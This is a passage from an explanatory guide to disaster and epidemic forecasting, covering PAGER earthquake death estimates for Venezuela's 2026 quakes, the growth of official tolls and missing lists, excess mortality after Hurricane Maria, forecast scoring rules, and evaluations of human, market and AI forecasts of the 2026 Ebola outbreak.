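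A changed case definition is the clearest reason to rebuild a forecast. After the Congolese health ministry changed what it counted as suspected Ebola cases in late May 2026, a likelihood ratio based on the fall in that count would have meant little. The forecaster can keep the existing estimate of infections but must re-estimate how infections translate into reported cases. A few weeks of counts under both definitions make this much easier.

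Repeated misses on the same side are another reason to distrust a model. If its median forecasts are right and their errors are independent, the chance that six results in a row fall on the same side of the median is 1 in 32. Forecasts that overlap in time share errors, so a run of misses among them is less surprising. The Gompertz curve for the Ebola outbreak had been too low in all four of its tests. These were all forecasts for the same day, so they counted as fewer than four independent failures, but they were still a reason to distrust the curve.

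A new mode of spread can also invalidate a model that has been working well. A model that assumes every Ebola outbreak starts with an infected animal omits virus that persists in survivors, as it did in North Kivu. It would therefore overestimate how much months without reported cases lower the risk of another outbreak.

Beck suggests asking whether underlying conditions have changed dramatically, and gives inflation after COVID-19 as an example. Annual US inflation had passed 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years and in none of the last 30, which suggested a chance between 0% and 20%, but hardly any of those years included a global pandemic. Beck admits staying too close to the base rate, but still advises keeping it when in doubt.

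Massey and Wu's experiment supports the same caution, since it found that people tend to see change too soon in stable settings. Suppose a week of data is nine times as likely if the model has broken down as if it still holds. If models like this one break down in 2% of weeks, one such week raises the chance that this one has broken down to only 16%, and a second raises it to 65%. If they break down in 20% of weeks, as they might early in an emergency, one such week raises the chance to 69%.

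When the evidence doesn't clearly favor the old model or the new one, the forecaster can run both, assign each a probability, and update those probabilities as new reports arrive. Only these later reports can fairly test the new model, because anyone can adjust a model to fit the errors that prompted the change.

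## Estimating the toll of a sudden disaster

Most people who die in an earthquake die within minutes or hours, so a forecaster has no growth rate in deaths to estimate, even though the count keeps rising after the first day. Two earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck northern Venezuela 39 seconds apart on 24 June 2026. By the next day, officials had confirmed about 164 deaths, according to the Vandenberg Coalition's *Fast Facts* (2026), which warned that any immediate figure would be much too low. Two months later, the official toll was 6,509.

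### A base rate for shaking

The US Geological Survey runs a system called PAGER that estimates earthquake deaths before anyone has counted them. *Accuracy Analysis of U.S. Geological Survey PAGER Alerts* (2020) reports that this usually takes about 20 minutes. After the 2008 earthquake in Wenchuan, China, PAGER took half an hour to report that 1.2 million people had been exposed to severe or worse shaking, according to *Rapid Exposure and Loss Estimates* by Earle, Wald and colleagues.

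PAGER starts from the share of people who died in past earthquakes when shaking of a given intensity hit similar buildings. This base rate uses a more specific reference class than "large earthquakes" because magnitude alone predicts deaths poorly. Venezuela's magnitude 7.3 earthquake of 2018 killed five people, while a magnitude 6.6 earthquake near Caracas in 1967 killed at least 240.

Jaiswal, Wald and Hearne (2009), in *Estimating Casualties for Large Earthquakes Worldwide Using an Empirical Approach*, give the death rate at shaking intensity S as

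ν(S) = Φ[ln(S/θ)/β]

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, θ is the intensity at which half of the people exposed would die, and β sets how steeply the rate rises. The expected toll is the death rate at each intensity multiplied by the number of people exposed to it, summed over all intensities:

E = Σ ν(S) × people exposed at S

Jaiswal and Wald (2010), in *An empirical model for global earthquake fatality estimation*, fitted θ and β for each country or region to deaths in earthquakes between 1973 and 2007. A country needed at least four fatal earthquakes to get its own values. Others share values with countries that have similar buildings and living conditions, which is a practical answer to the reference class problem. Jaiswal and colleagues also found that a few events dominate the record, with 25 earthquakes causing about 80% of all deaths from shaking since 1900.

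PAGER then turns E into a probability for each range of deaths, using a log-normal distribution whose spread, ζ, reflects how far the model missed in past earthquakes:

P(a to b deaths) = Φ[ln(b/E)/ζ] − Φ[ln(a/E)/ζ]

#### Three alerts for Venezuela

USGS (2026) issued its first alert for the magnitude 7.5 earthquake 66 minutes after it struck, and revised the alert many times as seismologists learned more about the fault.

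| Time since the earthquake | 100–1,000 deaths | 1,000–10,000 | 10,000–100,000 | Over 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 17% | 43% | 31% | 7% |
| 1 day | 5% | 27% | 44% | 24% |
| 2½ weeks | – | 18% | 43% | 38% |

The alerts do not list θ, β or ζ, but values of 9.78, 0.10 and 1.95 reproduce all these percentages to within about one point. With those inferred values, the calculation looks like this:

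| Shaking intensity | Death rate | Exposed, first alert | Exposed, after 1 day | Exposed, after 2½ weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VII (very strong) | 0.04% | 2,828,000 | 6,365,000 | 6,176,000 |
| VIII (severe) | 2.2% | 186,000 | 491,000 | 1,248,000 |
| IX (violent) | 20% | 1,000 | 54,000 | 117,000 |
| Central estimate of deaths | | 5,500 | 24,500 | 54,000 |

Each step up in intensity multiplies the death rate many times, so the toll depends mostly on how many people were in the worst-hit places. The first alert estimated that 187,000 people were exposed to severe or violent shaking. The USGS alert in mid-July raised that estimate to nearly 1.4 million. It also put the coastal city of La Guaira at intensity IX, up from VII in the USGS alert after one day. A change to the mapped shape of the fault probably explains part of these increases. USGS's *2026 Venezuela Sequence Earthquake-Triggered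 Landslide Hazards* notes that the shaking maps fitted the observed landslides better after the change.

The first alert came closest to the official toll, probably by luck. It put too few people in the strongest shaking, but the model's death rates may have been too high for these buildings, which would have offset that error. Better maps corrected the number of people in the strongest shaking but not the death rates.

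Even with a perfect map, a ζ of 1.95 would put the 95% interval around 5,500 deaths at about 120 to 250,000. The alert was still useful on the first evening, because it gave an 81% chance of more than 1,000 deaths when almost none had been confirmed. But a relief agency couldn't use it to determine whether to expect 3,000 deaths or 30,000.

The alerts also cover only deaths from structural damage, and may miss the effect of a second earthquake on buildings weakened by the first. In Türkiye in February 2023, a magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck about nine hours after one of magnitude 7.8. More than six weeks later, the USGS (2023) alert for the first earthquake gave a 36% chance of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths and a 28% chance of 1,000 to 10,000, which implies a central estimate of about 21,000. Goldberg, Taymaz and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Rapid characterization of the February 2023 Kahramanmaraş,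 Turkey, earthquake sequence* that using a map of the strongest shaking at each place from either earthquake would have raised the estimate to 30,000. The official toll in Türkiye alone eventually passed 53,000.

### How the official count grew

In Venezuela, the death toll rose from 589 to at least 920 within a day, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Venezuela earthquakes* (2026), and reached 1,430 the following day (6abc, *Venezuela earthquake death toll rises to 1,430 as desperation mounts*, 2026). A week after the earthquakes, it had passed 2,295 (MercoPress, *Venezuela's quake toll passes 2,295 a week on*, 2026). Later reports put it at over 3,600 (ABC News, *Death toll from Venezuela earthquakes climbs over 3,600*, 2026), 4,490 (MercoPress, *Venezuela quake toll rises to 4,490 as government defends withholding missing figure*, 2026), 5,346 (Figuera, *Cifra de fallecidos por los terremotos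 asciende a 5.346, según balance oficial*, 2026) and past 6,000 (CNA, *Death toll from Venezuela quakes rises past 6,000*, 2026). Runrun.es' *Cinco meses de los terremotos* (2026) also gives a later figure.

| Date (2026) | Days since the earthquakes | Official deaths | Share of 6,509 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 1 | 164 | 3% | Vandenberg Coalition |
| 26 June | 2 | 920 | 14% | ABC7 San Francisco |
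| 27 June | 3 | 1,430 | 22% | 6abc |
| 1 July | 7 | 2,295 | 35% | MercoPress |
| 8 July | 14 | 3,685 | 57% | ABC News |
| 12 July | 18 | 4,490 | 69% | MercoPress |
| 21 July | 27 | 5,346 | 82% | Figuera |
| 3 August | 40 | Over 6,000 | Over 92% | CNA |
| 24 August | 61 | 6,509 | 100% | Runrun.es |

An early official toll is the number of bodies found so far, as Scientific American explained after Haiti's 2021 earthquake. It rises only as fast as searchers find more. After one week, Türkiye had counted about 31,600 deaths, or 59% of its eventual total, while Venezuela had counted 35% of its own. A forecaster who assumed that Venezuela would count as quickly as Türkiye would have projected only 3,900 deaths on 1 July.

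The last row gives the toll when officials stopped publishing updates, before the count was complete. Runrun.es reported on 24 November that the figure had not changed for three months, although volunteers were still recovering bodies. In August the toll had been rising by about 24 a day, and that rate had been halving roughly every two weeks. If the updates had continued on that trend, they would have added about 300 deaths.

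### Updating PAGER with the first death counts

PAGER's alerts used none of these counts. Ruling out tolls lower than the current count is an obvious correction that can make a forecast worse. By mid-July, officials had recorded 4,490 deaths. Removing all lower totals from that week's alert reduces the chance of a toll below 10,000 from 19% to about 10%. The forecast rises because the correction doesn't account for the slowdown in the count, which was more informative than the count itself.

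A better method treats an early count as an uncertain share of the final one, much as a nowcast does. Suppose a forecaster on the third day thinks that officials have usually counted a quarter of the dead by then, give or take a factor of three. The 1,430 deaths then point to about 5,700. On a logarithmic scale, each estimate gets a weight of 1 divided by its variance:

weight on the count = (1/1.10²) / (1/1.10² + 1/1.95²) = 76%

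Here 1.10 is the logarithm of three, and 1.95 is PAGER's ζ. Combining 5,700 with the day-old PAGER estimate of 24,500 gives about 8,100 deaths, with a 95% upper limit of 53,000. If the forecaster had expected half of the deaths to have been reported already, the estimate would have been about 4,800.

USGS scientists and their colleagues have developed this idea further. *An efficient Bayesian framework for updating PAGER loss estimates* (Noh, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that revises the estimate each time a new count arrives, allowing for errors in both the model and the reports. In three example earthquakes, the method reached the correct alert level within the first day. *Near real-time updating of pager loss estimates* (Engler, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2021) reports that the method still reached the correct level within 24 hours when the first alert was assumed to be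 two levels off.

These results are encouraging, but the alert level is a lenient test for the largest disasters because PAGER's red level covers any death toll of 1,000 or more. Venezuela's alert was red from the first version, and would have been correct whether 2,000 or 200,000 people had died. Three earthquakes are also too few to show how well the method works when governments count deaths at very different speeds.

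Low early counts are sometimes right. After Haiti's 2021 earthquake, the first reports suggested a toll at the lower end of PAGER's range, and officials could not easily tell whether the count was lagging or PAGER's estimate was too high. About 2,200 people had died, so the lower end was correct. A rule of raising early counts to match PAGER would have overestimated the deaths.

Reliable counts are also hard to get. Wang, Engler and colleagues (2024), in *Near-real-time earthquake-induced fatality estimation*, used language models to extract casualty figures from online reports, reconciled conflicting figures, and fed the result into a Bayesian update. In real-time tests on earthquakes in 2021 and 2022, the system was faster than USGS staff searching by hand and about as accurate. Engler, Noh and colleagues, in *Operational Testing of an Efficient Bayesian Framework for Updating Pager Fatality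 Estimates*, list other practical problems, including finding reputable sources and deciding which revisions are large enough to justify a new alert.

### Why lists of missing people shrink

The number of missing people usually falls as the death count rises, often by far more than the number of bodies found. On 27 June, 6abc reported at least 68,900 people missing in Venezuela. Four days later, ABC News' *Venezuela earthquakes latest* (2026) reported nearly 50,000, and in early August CNA reported up to 10,000. The missing total had fallen by about 59,000, while the official death toll had risen by about 4,600. Even if all the newly counted dead had been on the first list of missing people, they would account for only 8% of the fall.

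| Disaster | Early list | Later figure | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Center, 2001 | Over 6,000 dead and missing in late September | – | 2,753 |
| Lahaina fire, Hawaii, 2023 | Over 1,000 missing in August | 66 missing a month after the fire | 102 |
| Kerr County floods, Texas, 2025 | About 160 missing on 8 July | 3 missing on 19 July | Over 115 |

Lists of missing people start too long because it is easier to report someone missing than to remove a name. When telephones fail, thousands of people who are safe cannot tell their families. Several relatives may report the same person, sometimes spelling the name differently, and each report can become a separate entry. In New York, families went to the police, hospitals and embassies, and officials spent years merging the lists. They were still removing names in 2003 because they could not confirm that some of the people had died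 or, in a few cases, had existed.

Venezuela's large figure came partly from a website where anyone could report a missing relative. A newsletter by rhinformatics (2026) noted on 27 June that the site listed about 68,000 people as missing and 13,000 as found, both reported by users. People who find a relative alive have little reason to update the site.

Publishing the names of missing people speeds up corrections to the count. On 24 August 2023, officials in Hawaii released 388 names that they had checked, and within about a day more than 100 of those people turned out to be safe. In Kerr County, the number of missing fell from about 160 to three, mostly because officials traced visitors who had gone home after the holiday weekend.

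These cases provide a rough way to forecast deaths from a list of missing people. Deaths in Lahaina were about a tenth of the early missing figure, and deaths at the World Trade Center were a little under half of the early total. Applying these shares to the 68,900 people listed as missing in Venezuela gives about 6,000 to 31,000 deaths. The lower end seems more plausible because Venezuela's list comes from an open website, which makes it more like the unchecked Lahaina list than the New York one. But two disasters are a very small reference class, and the New York total also included people already known to be dead.

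Some missing lists are too short. Venezuela's official figure has stayed at 157 since the day after the earthquakes. According to Runrun.es, the foreign ministries of Chile, Spain, Italy and Portugal have together reported at least 305 people missing, nearly twice the government's count of everyone missing. A list can also grow at first, as rescuers reach more places. Two days after a magnitude 7.8 earthquake in the Philippines in June 2026, the number of people missing rose from four to 17, according to Terra Daily's *Death toll from Philippines quake rises to 46*.

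Body counts can also fall. In Lahaina, officials had counted 115 deaths by late August 2023 but cut the number to 97 in September, after DNA tests showed that some remains they had counted separately belonged to the same person. The toll later rose to 102. Srikanth and Petley point out that such revisions are normal, because officials have to verify each death and decide whether the disaster caused it.

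Venezuela's official toll of 6,509 is best read as a minimum. The toll would be about 16,500 if everyone on CNA's list of up to 10,000 missing people had died and none of them were among the roughly 500 deaths added later in August. Many entries on the list were probably duplicates or people who were safe, so the true toll seems likely to be between 7,000 and 16,000. It could therefore be above or below PAGER's 10,000 boundary.

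### Counting deaths that nobody attributed to the disaster

Neither bodies in the rubble nor names on a missing list account for someone who dies weeks later because a power cut stopped their dialysis. Excess mortality includes such deaths:

excess deaths = all deaths in a period − deaths expected without the disaster

An estimate of excess deaths requires no decision about the cause of each death, but the result depends on the period chosen and the number of deaths expected without the disaster. Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, shows how much both matter.

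| Estimate | What it measured | Period | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | Deaths that officials attributed to the hurricane | Official count by December 2017 | – |
| 4,645 | Excess deaths, from a household survey | 20 September to 31 December 2017 | 793–8,498 |
| 2,975 | Excess deaths, from death registrations | September 2017 to February 2018 | 2,658–3,290 |

The count of 64 was low because it included a death only if the authorities certified the hurricane as its cause. Doctors had little training in when to attribute a death to the hurricane, and certification went through a forensic institute in San Juan at a time when travel was difficult. Most deaths that followed a loss of electricity or medical care were recorded as ordinary deaths from heart disease, diabetes or other illnesses.

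Nishant Kishore and colleagues published the survey in 2018. They had visited 3,299 randomly chosen households with 9,522 members, and found 38 deaths between the hurricane and the end of the year. At the previous year's death rate, there would have been about 23. The estimate was therefore based on about 15 extra deaths, each representing more than 300 across the island. Chance variation in a count as small as 38 is enough to explain the very wide interval.

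The survey also missed deaths among people who lived alone, because nobody was left in the household to report them. A larger sample would not remove this bias. Adjusting for it raised the estimate above 5,000.

The Puerto Rican government commissioned the third estimate from Carlos Santos-Burgoa and colleagues at George Washington University. They used death registrations for the whole island, so sampling error was no longer a problem. Their main difficulty was estimating how many deaths to expect in normal conditions, because about 8% of the population had left by February. Suppose 14,000 people would normally die in those six months. If the population is on average 5% smaller, only 13,300 deaths should be expected, and the estimated excess rises by 700.

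The two excess-death estimates are consistent, since 2,975 is well inside the survey's interval. The registration estimate is better because Puerto Rico registers nearly all deaths, and the government adopted it as the official toll in August 2018. But the survey had already shown three months earlier that the official count at the time was far too low, since even the survey's lower limit of 793 was 12 times that count. News reports that gave 4,645 as if it were a count omitted this lower limit, which was the most cautious part of the result and the strongest evidence against the official figure.

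### From the first day to the following months

On the first day, a forecaster should start from the physical facts. For an earthquake, that means using PAGER's full set of probabilities and checking them again whenever the shaking map changes. For a flood or fire, the forecaster can make a rougher estimate by multiplying the number of people in the affected area by the death rates in several comparable disasters. The first body count sets a minimum but should otherwise barely change the estimate. Before seeing the counts for the third and seventh days, the forecaster should also write down what share of deaths officials are likely to have counted by each day.

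During the first week, forecasters can use each new count to update the estimate, giving less weight to counts whose share of the total deaths is more uncertain. They should keep confirmed deaths and missing people in separate series and never add them together. For each list of missing people, it helps to know who can add names, who removes them, and whether anyone has merged duplicates. If officials have lists of names from morgues, hospitals and families, forecasters can match them to make a capture-recapture estimate. Towns that have reported nothing need particular attention, since rescuers may not have reached them.

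In the following months, the forecaster should track how quickly the death count grows and, if the updates stop, find out why. Once death registrations are reasonably complete, an excess mortality estimate can include the indirect deaths, but it should explicitly allow for people who have moved away. If the government does not release the registrations, a household survey can replace them, provided it is large enough to find more than a few dozen deaths. The forecaster should state which deaths the final figure covers and over what period, so that nobody compares a count of bodies with an estimate of excess deaths.

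## Stating a forecast so that it can be checked, and the record so far

A forecast needs the same care as a death toll about what exactly it counts. In early June 2026, an official could have said that the Ebola outbreak in the DRC might get much worse over the summer. Whatever happened next, nobody could have shown that this was wrong. A version that others could check might look like this:

| Part of the forecast | Example, written on 8 June 2026 |
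|---|---|
| Quantity | Total confirmed cases in the DRC, excluding Uganda |
| Date | 1 September 2026, meaning the date on which the data end |
| Source | WHO's outbreak notices, using the last count on or before that date |
| Distribution | 5% chance of fewer than 900 cases, 50% of fewer than 3,000, 95% of fewer than 30,000 |
| Data used | WHO's count of 515 cases as of 6 June, as first published |
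| Main assumptions | Laboratories keep expanding, and no vaccine is in use by September |
| What would change it | Two weeks of falling confirmations while the number of tests holds steady |

The probabilities only illustrate the form, since anyone choosing them now has the benefit of hindsight.

The rule about dates matters because WHO counted 5,794 cases as of 26 August and 6,757 as of 7 September. Without a rule, two people could settle the same question with answers almost 1,000 cases apart. Revisions cause similar disputes. Good Judgment Open's *Between the week starting 9 November 2025 and week starting 29 March* (2025), a question on a public forecasting site, asked whether 40 or more US measles cases would be reported in a single week. It counted only revisions published one week after the first report. Good Judgment Open's *How many confirmed cases of measles will be reported in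 Canada* (2026) specifies the web page, table column and hour for reading the 2026 total. But it gives the reading date as 18 January 2026, five days before the question opened, presumably by mistake for 2027.

A forecaster should also state which version of the data the forecast used. Aygün and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a Google AI system had predicted COVID-19 hospital admissions 11% better than CDC's combined forecast for the 2024/25 season. They had tested the system afterwards on revised data, while the teams behind CDC's forecast had only the figures available at the time. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, showed that this explained practically the whole gain. Where the latest figure had later changed by 1% or less, the two forecasts were equally good. Where it had changed by more than a quarter, the AI system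 appeared 31% better. (A revised version then entered the 2025/26 competitions in real time and came top for all three diseases, so the system was good even though the first test was not.)

Assumptions about policy matter for a similar reason. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) describes an epidemic model that uses a language model to estimate how people will change their contacts. Most of its remaining failures were forecasts that assumed the old rules would continue after a lockdown had begun. A reader who knows about such an assumption can discard the forecast on the day the rules change.

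### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability p that a forecaster gave and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. The community forecast on Metaculus' *Will the next Ebola outbreak kill less than 1,000 people?* (2016) was 80%, and the answer was yes, so the score was 0.2², or 0.04. The community forecast on Metaculus' *Will the latest Ebola outbreak be stopped before it claims a hundred* (2018) was 25%, and the answer was no, so the score was 0.25², or about 0.06. Some studies use Brier's original version, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and so gives scores twice as large.

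Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by giving their honest probability. If the true chance is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q. The second term depends only on the question and is largest when the chance is 50%. A score of 0.2 may therefore be excellent on hard questions and poor on easy ones, so it is risky to compare forecasters who answered different questions.

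The log score is −ln(p), where p is now the probability given to whatever actually happened. Some researchers leave out the minus sign, so that a higher score is better. The log score also rewards honest forecasts, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily.

| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
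| 1% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 0% | 1 | Infinite |

Someone who gave a catastrophe a 1% chance and someone who ruled it out have nearly the same Brier score after it happens. The log score seems better suited to emergencies, where the difference between 1% and zero can determine whether anyone prepares. But a single zero given to an event that then happens can ruin a whole record, and some zeros come from the way people enter their forecasts. In *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025) asked experts to place 20 chips, each worth 5%, on ranges of future case counts. For January 2020, the experts gave no chance of 20 or more cases in the Congolese health zone of Beni, which then had 22. An expert who believed the chance was 2% could not have entered it with 5% chips.

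### Scoring a range

Most early forecasts in an emergency are ranges. The interval score for a range from l to u starts with its width and adds a penalty if the outcome x falls outside:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × distance by which x misses the range

Here α is the probability left outside the range, so a 90% interval has an α of 0.1 and a multiplier of 20. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% interval of 100 to 400 cases and the outcome is 600. The width is 300 and the miss is 200, so the score is 300 + 20 × 200, or 4,300. If the outcome had been 350, the score would have been 300. A wider range of 50 to 1,000 would have scored 950 for either outcome.

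Because of the multiplier, forecasters get their best expected score here too by reporting the limits they believe. Raising the upper limit by one case always adds 1 to the score, but takes 20 off if the outcome lies above the limit. These effects balance on average when the outcome has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the limit, as it should at the top of a central 90% interval.

The weighted interval score, which researchers used to compare nowcasts, combines the interval scores for several ranges with the error of the median. For example, forecasters for the German and Polish COVID-19 hub submitted a median and 11 ranges each week.

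When counts can grow tenfold, these scores depend almost entirely on the largest outbreaks. A range of 1,000 to 4,000 with an outcome of 6,000 scores 43,000, although the forecaster made the same proportional error as before. Taking logarithms first removes the difference. Both forecasts then score

ln(4) + 20 × ln(1.5) = 9.5

Analysts usually add 1 before taking the logarithm of counts that may be zero. A log scale suits questions about growth, because it scores a forecast of a third of the true number the same as a forecast of three times that number. It suits hospital planning less well, because it can give the same score to a forecast that is three beds short and one that is 3,000 beds short.

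### Calibration and simple baselines

Useful forecasts must be well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as predicted, and as specific as the evidence allows. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Someone who gave every new Ebola outbreak a 5% chance of passing 3,000 cases would be well calibrated over the historical record, but would never distinguish a dangerous outbreak from a minor one.

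A forecast should also beat a simple baseline, such as repeating the last count, extending the recent trend or quoting the base rate. Forecasts can fail this test. In *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) examined bets on the site Polymarket. A standard statistical model that used only past measles counts had log scores about 34% better than the market's over the first four months of 2026, and it scored better in every month. On influenza, the bets did worse than most of the individual models submitted to CDC, and adding the bets to CDC's combined forecast did not improve its Brier or log score.

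The traders could have avoided some of their errors without knowing any epidemiology. In the first influenza market, they put almost 8% of the probability on totals lower than the number already reported, although a cumulative count could not fall. The markets were small, with about $15,000 to $25,000 traded in an average week, and the influenza result covers only 16 markets. Still, Dudley and Magdaleno gave the traders an advantage by including prices from after the rival forecasts were due.

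### People's forecasts of COVID-19 and mpox

*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports an April 2020 survey that asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to predict the pandemic's toll by the end of the year. The experts, recruited through social media, were mostly statisticians, modellers and clinicians, and 19 were epidemiologists.

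| United Kingdom, end of 2020 | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| Infections | 4 million | 250,000 | About 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections | 9.5 | 40 | About 11.8 |

The experts were clearly better, particularly on infections, where the public's median was too low by a factor of 25. But both groups were overconfident. Each person gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer, and for deaths only 36% of the experts' ranges and 10% of the public's did. Among members of the public who scored well on a numeracy test, the figure was 16%, so skill with numbers explained little of the experts' advantage.

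McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, got better ranges from specialists in infectious disease modelling. They ran 13 weekly surveys in the United States from February to May 2020 and averaged the experts' probabilities. A total of 41 experts took part, with 15 to 22 answering each week. In the first four surveys, the median forecast of confirmed cases at the end of the week was on average 51% too low. Over the other nine, the average error was 2.5%. All 13 of the 90% intervals contained the reported count. The experts also underestimated the year's deaths. Their median forecasts were between 150,000 and just over 250,000, and 336,802 deaths were reported, but each of their five ranges included that number.

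Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, compared people's forecasts with models' forecasts over 21 weeks from October 2020. Thirty-two researchers and volunteers took part, though typically only six forecast any one number. For forecasts two weeks ahead, the crowd's weighted interval score, where lower is better, was 11% lower than the combined models' score for cases and 26% higher for deaths.

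People probably did well on cases because they could react to news. They adjusted fastest in November, after Germany announced a partial lockdown and changed its testing rules. For deaths, a model can calculate the delay between cases and deaths more reliably than a person can guess it. Human judgement may also be less reliable for unfamiliar diseases. In two earlier comparisons by Farrow and colleagues, people beat models on seasonal influenza in the United States but lost to them on chikungunya, which was new to the Americas.

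The crowd's ranges were far too narrow, as the table shows.

| Forecasters | Forecast | Intended coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| British experts, individually (Recchia and colleagues) | Deaths in 2020 | 75% | 36% |
| British public, individually | Deaths in 2020 | 75% | 10% |
| American experts, pooled (McAndrew and Reich) | Cases by the end of the week | 90% | 100% |
| Crowd (Bosse and colleagues) | Cases two weeks ahead | 90% | 55% |
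| Crowd | Cases four weeks ahead | 90% | 38% |

Part of the gap between the pooled experts and the crowd may come from how the researchers combined the forecasts. Suppose one person's 90% interval is 1,000 to 2,000 cases and another's is 4,000 to 8,000. McAndrew and Reich averaged probabilities, which would give a range from just over 1,000 to just under 8,000. Bosse and colleagues averaged the limits, which would give 2,500 to 5,000 and hide that the two people disagreed completely. When individuals are overconfident, averaging their probabilities is safer.

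For *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024), McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues collected 1,275 forecasts from 442 Metaculus users on six questions about the 2022 outbreak. Individuals made the opposite error, mostly predicting too small an outbreak. The combined forecast beat three simple baselines (no change, a linear trend and steady doubling) from two to eight weeks ahead, but the no-change baseline did better at one week.

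The combined forecast's ranges hardly narrowed as the deadline approached. A week before the deadline for Canada's total, it still gave a 10% chance of fewer than 38 cases, although Canada already had 260. The site does not let users give any value a probability of zero. It also asked for some forecasts on a logarithmic scale, where a modest-looking curve can have a very long upper tail. Those forecasts scored better because the tail reached the true number, but McAndrew and colleagues doubt that users intended the tail to be so long. On the remaining question, whether WHO would declare an international emergency, the forecast was still about 40% a week before WHO did so. That gives a Brier score of 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

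### The record on Ebola

Forecasts of the West African Ebola epidemic tended to be too high, unlike the forecasts that underestimated COVID-19. According to a review cited by Recchia and colleagues, only 37% of published forecasts came within 50% of the actual number of deaths, and four of the seven best-case scenarios were too high.

Munday and colleagues studied the last months of the 2018–2020 outbreak in eastern DRC. They interviewed 15 experts, most of them from WHO and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, and compared their forecasts for individual health zones with those of two models. Overall, the experts' pooled forecasts performed about as well as the models'. Twelve of the 15 experts overestimated how many zones would have at least two cases. For December 2019, the experts gave Mandima a 72% chance of this, and it had no cases. They were better at judging when the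 outbreak would end, while both models did badly in March 2020, when no cases occurred.

The 2026 outbreak has a much thinner record. On 8 June, the forecast on a Metaculus question, apparently from nine forecasters, was 1,442 confirmed cases by 1 September and 3,680 by the end of the outbreak. The DRC had passed 1,442 by 1 July, when TravelHealthPro's *Outbreak Updates* (2026) gave 1,460 cases. By 22 August it had 5,514, according to ESCMID, which was already 3.8 times the forecast for 1 September.

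A simple baseline that extended the recent pace of confirmations would have come closer. The DRC had confirmed an average of 39 cases a day over the ten days to 6 June, which would have led to a total of about 3,900 by 1 September. Even the slower pace of 23 a day on 1 June, after the surge from the testing backlog, would have led to about 2,500. The total could have ended at 1,442 only if confirmations had dropped immediately to about 11 a day. With so few forecasters, the most likely explanation for such a low figure is that some had not updated their forecasts since the count was much lower.

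The forecast for the whole outbreak is harder to criticise. For an outbreak that has reached 515 cases, the Pareto model fitted to past Ebola outbreaks gives a median final size of about 1,450, so the forecast was well above the base rate. The same model gives a 12% chance of passing the 12,550 cases that WHO had counted by 2 December. An outcome far above the median doesn't prove the forecast was bad if the forecaster allowed for it in the upper tail.

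#### Tests of AI systems

Metaculus' *How many deaths will be attributed to the 2026 Ebola Bundibugyo outbreak* (2026) asked how many deaths Africa CDC would report for Ituri by 31 May. The combined estimate of the 34 forecasters, all AI systems, was 187, and the question resolved at 301. The question was part of a tournament that Metaculus' *MiniBench* describes as fully automated and for bots, and the rules don't allow Metaculus entrants to have a human in the loop.

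The estimate was too low by a factor of 1.6, but this error is weak evidence of how well the bots understood the outbreak. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) reported only 49 laboratory-confirmed deaths by 31 May and 91 by 6 June. The count of 301 must therefore have included suspected deaths, which already numbered 223 on 24 May. A bot that read "attributed" as "confirmed" could have predicted the confirmed deaths perfectly and still scored terribly. Metaculus (2026) warns that these questions are somewhat noisier than others because software writes and resolves them.

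*Planetary Prediction Engine* (Ma, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers and colleagues, tested another AI system on where the virus would spread. The system ranked the country's 519 health zones by risk in each of five weeks between May and July. Of the 18 zones that the virus newly reached, 15 had been in that week's top ten (83%, with a 95% interval of 61% to 94%). The figure for the Congolese national laboratory's model was about 73%.

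Both results are impressive for a list of ten zones out of 519, and such a list could help teams decide where to send tests. But the difference between the systems is about two zones, and a system with a true success rate of 73% would find at least 15 of 18 about a quarter of the time. The ranking also gives no probabilities, so nobody can check its calibration.

### What a few outcomes can prove

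Even a large tournament can fail to show which of two good forecasters is better. Metaculus (2026) compared a team of bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions about politics, business, health and other subjects in early 2026. The professionals won by 1.25 points, with a 95% interval from −2.37 to 4.87. A year earlier they had won by 20 points. The bots have clearly improved, and newer models have since replaced the ones they used. But 99 questions were too few to show whether the bots or the professionals were better. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so confirming a lead of 1.25 points would take about 830 questions.

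Those questions covered many subjects, whereas forecasts about one outbreak tend to be right or wrong together. If the virus spreads faster than expected, forecasts of cases, deaths and affected provinces will all be too low. By the formula for reports that share a source, ten forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as fewer than two independent ones. The same caution applies to the studies of human judgement, since all six mpox questions concerned one outbreak. Recchia and colleagues calculated three of their four outcomes from one set of estimated death rates, so an error in those rates would have affected all three.

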